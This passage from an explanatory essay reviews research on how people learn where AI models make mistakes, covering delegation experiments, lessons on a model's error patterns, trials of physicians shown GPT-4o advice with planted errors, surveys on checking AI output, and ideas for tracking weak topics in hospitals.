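Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to AI, and found out after each choice whether it had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while AI solved 66 percent of each. The best policy was to use people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones. But when the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 percent of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

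The mistake had a fairly small effect. On the final 20 problems, AI alone would have solved 13.2 on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux also chose the problems to make this mistake likely. Still, the participants had colour-coded problems and immediate feedback, which physicians don't have.

Projection can also lead people to reject a good tool. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. These answers were equally useless, but some were further from the question than others. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy, and a reply about where to install the seat is more understandable than one about baby food. Of the participants who saw the stranger mistakes, 39 percent chose to receive a link to Dewey, compared with 49 percent of those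 who saw the more understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful. A doctor who reacted the same way might abandon a model over an absurd mistake and stay with one whose mistakes were plausible, even though plausible mistakes are harder to catch.

A newer experiment found less sign of projection. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could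 easily be due to chance.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. Their participants saw the diagrams in order of complexity, which made the pattern fairly obvious. But participants also reacted weakly to the number of failures. Their bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool failed five times in ten instead of once, while someone who took the failure rate at face value would have lowered their bid from 45 cents to 25. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which gave them a reason to bid less, but this doesn't explain why the drop was so small.

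People may also carry expectations from one kind of task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that users formed one overall impression of an AI system and were slow to revise it. A lawyer who had seen a model write excellent letters might therefore expect too much of its legal research. The finding seems to conflict with the survey by Vafa and colleagues, in which most answers did not change people's expectations, but a single answer may be too little to change an impression built up over many.

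### Finding errors worth teaching

If users can't work out for themselves where a model fails, somebody could tell them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied a method for doing this in four steps:

1. Collect questions that the model has answered, and separate the right answers from the wrong ones.
2. Use software to describe the kinds of question that the model often gets wrong.
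3. Turn the descriptions into advice and teach it to users.
4. Test whether the users have benefited.

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues tried the whole method on GPT-3.5. People who learned the model's error patterns answered exam questions no more accurately with its help than before. Stringham and colleagues then investigated which step had failed.

The researchers first asked whether there were any patterns worth teaching, and used two measures to decide. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in a group of questions. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from a hospital and gets 100 wrong.

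| Group of questions | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything about drugs | 420 | 80 | 80% | 0.19 |
| Doses for patients with weak kidneys | 35 | 25 | 25% | 0.71 |
| One rare drug interaction | 1 | 3 | 3% | 3.00 |

The best warning to teach is the one about kidney patients, because it is specific enough to act on and covers a quarter of the errors. A warning about all drug questions would apply to half of what the doctors ask, and the model answers most of those correctly. A warning about the rare interaction would hardly ever be useful.

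Stringham and colleagues counted a group of questions as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of them wrong (an error ratio of 0.5), though they add that a lower cut-off may make sense in medicine. When they sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required, five groups met the cut-off for GPT-3.5 and covered 38 percent of its errors. Only one group did for GPT-4o, and it covered 11 percent. A user who learned that one pattern perfectly would have had no warning of the other 89 percent of GPT-4o's errors, although sorting the problems another way might have revealed more patterns.

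The researchers then tested whether software could find the patterns without being given the labels. They compared four methods, and another model rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's descriptions matched the known patterns. The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the questions the tested model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. It scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the tested model and the questions. The method from the 2023 study scored no higher than 3.3. Descriptions rated 3 often left out something essential. In the hospital example, such a description might warn doctors about doses without mentioning the kidneys.

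### Whether the lessons worked

Stringham and colleagues also doubted the test used in the 2023 study. A lawyer may learn that a model is unreliable on tax treaties but still answer no better, because the lawyer knows nothing about tax treaties. The researchers therefore tested whether people could predict when the model would be wrong.

Twenty participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the model for each of 20 exam questions. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at predicting its failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

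The lessons used the flawed descriptions from the 2023 study, but people still learned something from them, so the choice of test probably explains a good part of the earlier failure. However, the benefit depended heavily on the subject.

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before the lesson | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
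| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

For questions about machine learning and moral scenarios, people seem to have applied descriptions that didn't fit. A doctor who has learned that a model is good at "questions about the heart" may likewise wrongly apply that description to a question about a heart drug for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

The study had no group that went through the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again. It also doesn't show that people would make better decisions. Steyvers and colleagues' participants could often recognise a doubtful answer but rarely had a better one. Professionals are better placed because they can look up the answer or ask a colleague.

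### Trained physicians and faulty advice

Most training for professionals is more general than this. It explains how models work, how to write instructions for them and why their answers need checking. Several trials have tested physicians in Pakistan after such training.

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians trained in AI worked through up to six written cases. Those who could consult a model scored 71.4 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6 percent for those who had only conventional resources. Both groups had received the training, so the trial measured the benefit of having the model, although the paper presents the result as evidence that physicians need training in AI. The model on its own scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it.

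A second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

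Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 percent, and those given advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 points across all six cases. If the errors did no harm on the three cases without them, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the other three.

The training did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show whether it did because it had no untrained group for comparison. Knowing GPT-4o's usual weaknesses also would not have helped anyone find the errors, because the researchers chose where to plant them. Training had disappointing results with medical students too. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on cases with a chatbot. They did not reliably distinguish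 when its influence was helpful from when it was harmful.

A warning at the moment of decision may help more. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light showing how accurate the recommendation was likely to be. The score was the average rating from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

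The trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The light probably did more, because the benchmark figure was the same for sound and faulty recommendations. The light may also work less well outside a trial. Other models can presumably spot an error that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's advice, but they may share the errors that ChatGPT makes by itself. The light would then be green despite the error.

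### What prompts people to check

Outside a trial, people usually decide for themselves whether to check an answer. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Seventy percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75 percent said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 13 percent said they always did.

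These figures probably overstate how much people check. When Kim and colleagues gave participants links to sources, the participants opened one in only about a quarter of cases. Many people said they checked because they had seen AI make mistakes or because the matter was important, such as work for a client. Those who didn't check said the task was trivial, they trusted AI, or checking would defeat the purpose of using it.

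Eleven percent said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. The question was open-ended, so more people may do this without having mentioned it. Kelley and colleagues point out that such people will skip the check when an error is hard to spot. Checking this way also makes the model seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and half of its errors look odd. A user who checks only odd answers finds 10 errors and thinks the model is right 90 percent of the time, when the true figure is 80. If a newer model makes five errors and only one looks odd, the user will think it is almost never wrong.

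Good experiences also lead people to check less. "At first I would check the results of AI," one respondent wrote, and explained that long use had made them more trusting. A radiology experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests how harmful this trust can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

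| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The opening run of ten right answers can't fully explain why people were misled, because wrong suggestions mislead people even without one. But it did make the system look more accurate than it was. A system that is right 70 percent of the time, as this one was afterwards, would get its first ten answers right only about 3 percent of the time. Ten right answers are weak evidence even when nobody has arranged them, because they can't rule out an error rate of 25 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level.

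Companies could remind people to check a model's answers, but people like some wordings more than others. Respondents in the survey liked instructions such as "double-check for accuracy", disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes, and especially disliked text about inconsistent results. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which sells AI products, and the survey measured what people like, which may differ from what makes them careful. Some respondents wanted something more useful than either kind of message. One asked, "What categories are more reliable?", which Stringham and colleagues' method tries to answer.

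### How long a lesson lasts

A list of reliable categories is correct only for the model it describes. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five error patterns and GPT-4o had one. Someone who learned the five and then switched to GPT-4o would have avoided at least four kinds of problem unnecessarily, and might not have known about GPT-4o's own pattern.

A model is often replaced before an expert has seen enough of its errors to learn where it fails. Suppose a physician asks one question a week about doses for kidney patients, and the model gets 10 percent of them wrong. If the hospital replaces the model after four months, the physician will have asked about 17 questions. One in six such physicians would have seen no errors, and most of the others would have seen one or two. This assumes they find out whether every answer was right. Providers can release models faster than this,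 and they don't always announce updates.

General lessons should last longer. It will probably remain true for some time that success on a hard question doesn't guarantee success on an easier one, and that ten good answers prove little. But the trials in Pakistan suggest that physicians who learn general lessons can still be misled by a particular piece of bad advice. People's expectations may also change as they get used to models, so Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating their survey.

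A hospital could use software to keep track of the topics on which a model often fails. It would need to test each new version of the model on questions with known answers, sorted by topic. With 30 questions per topic, flagging any topic with seven or more errors would catch 92 percent of the topics on which the model is wrong a third of the time, and wrongly flag only 3 percent of those on which it is wrong a tenth of the time. The hospital could then warn doctors whenever they asked about a flagged topic, and update the list without retraining anyone. But the software would have to recognise which topic each question belongs to, and participants in Stringham and colleagues' study often got that wrong.
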